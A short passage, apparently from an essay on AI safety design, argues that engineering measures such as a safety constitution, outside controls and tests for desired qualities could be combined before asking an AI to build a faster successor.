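The proposals in the last two rows depend least on philosophy and most on ordinary engineering, and makers could combine them. They could put a safety constitution and outside controls in place, set the system to work on faults they can measure, and ask for a faster successor only once they had tests for the qualities they wanted it to keep. "Build a faster version of yourself" is an easy instruction to give because makers need only a way to measure speed before the first run.
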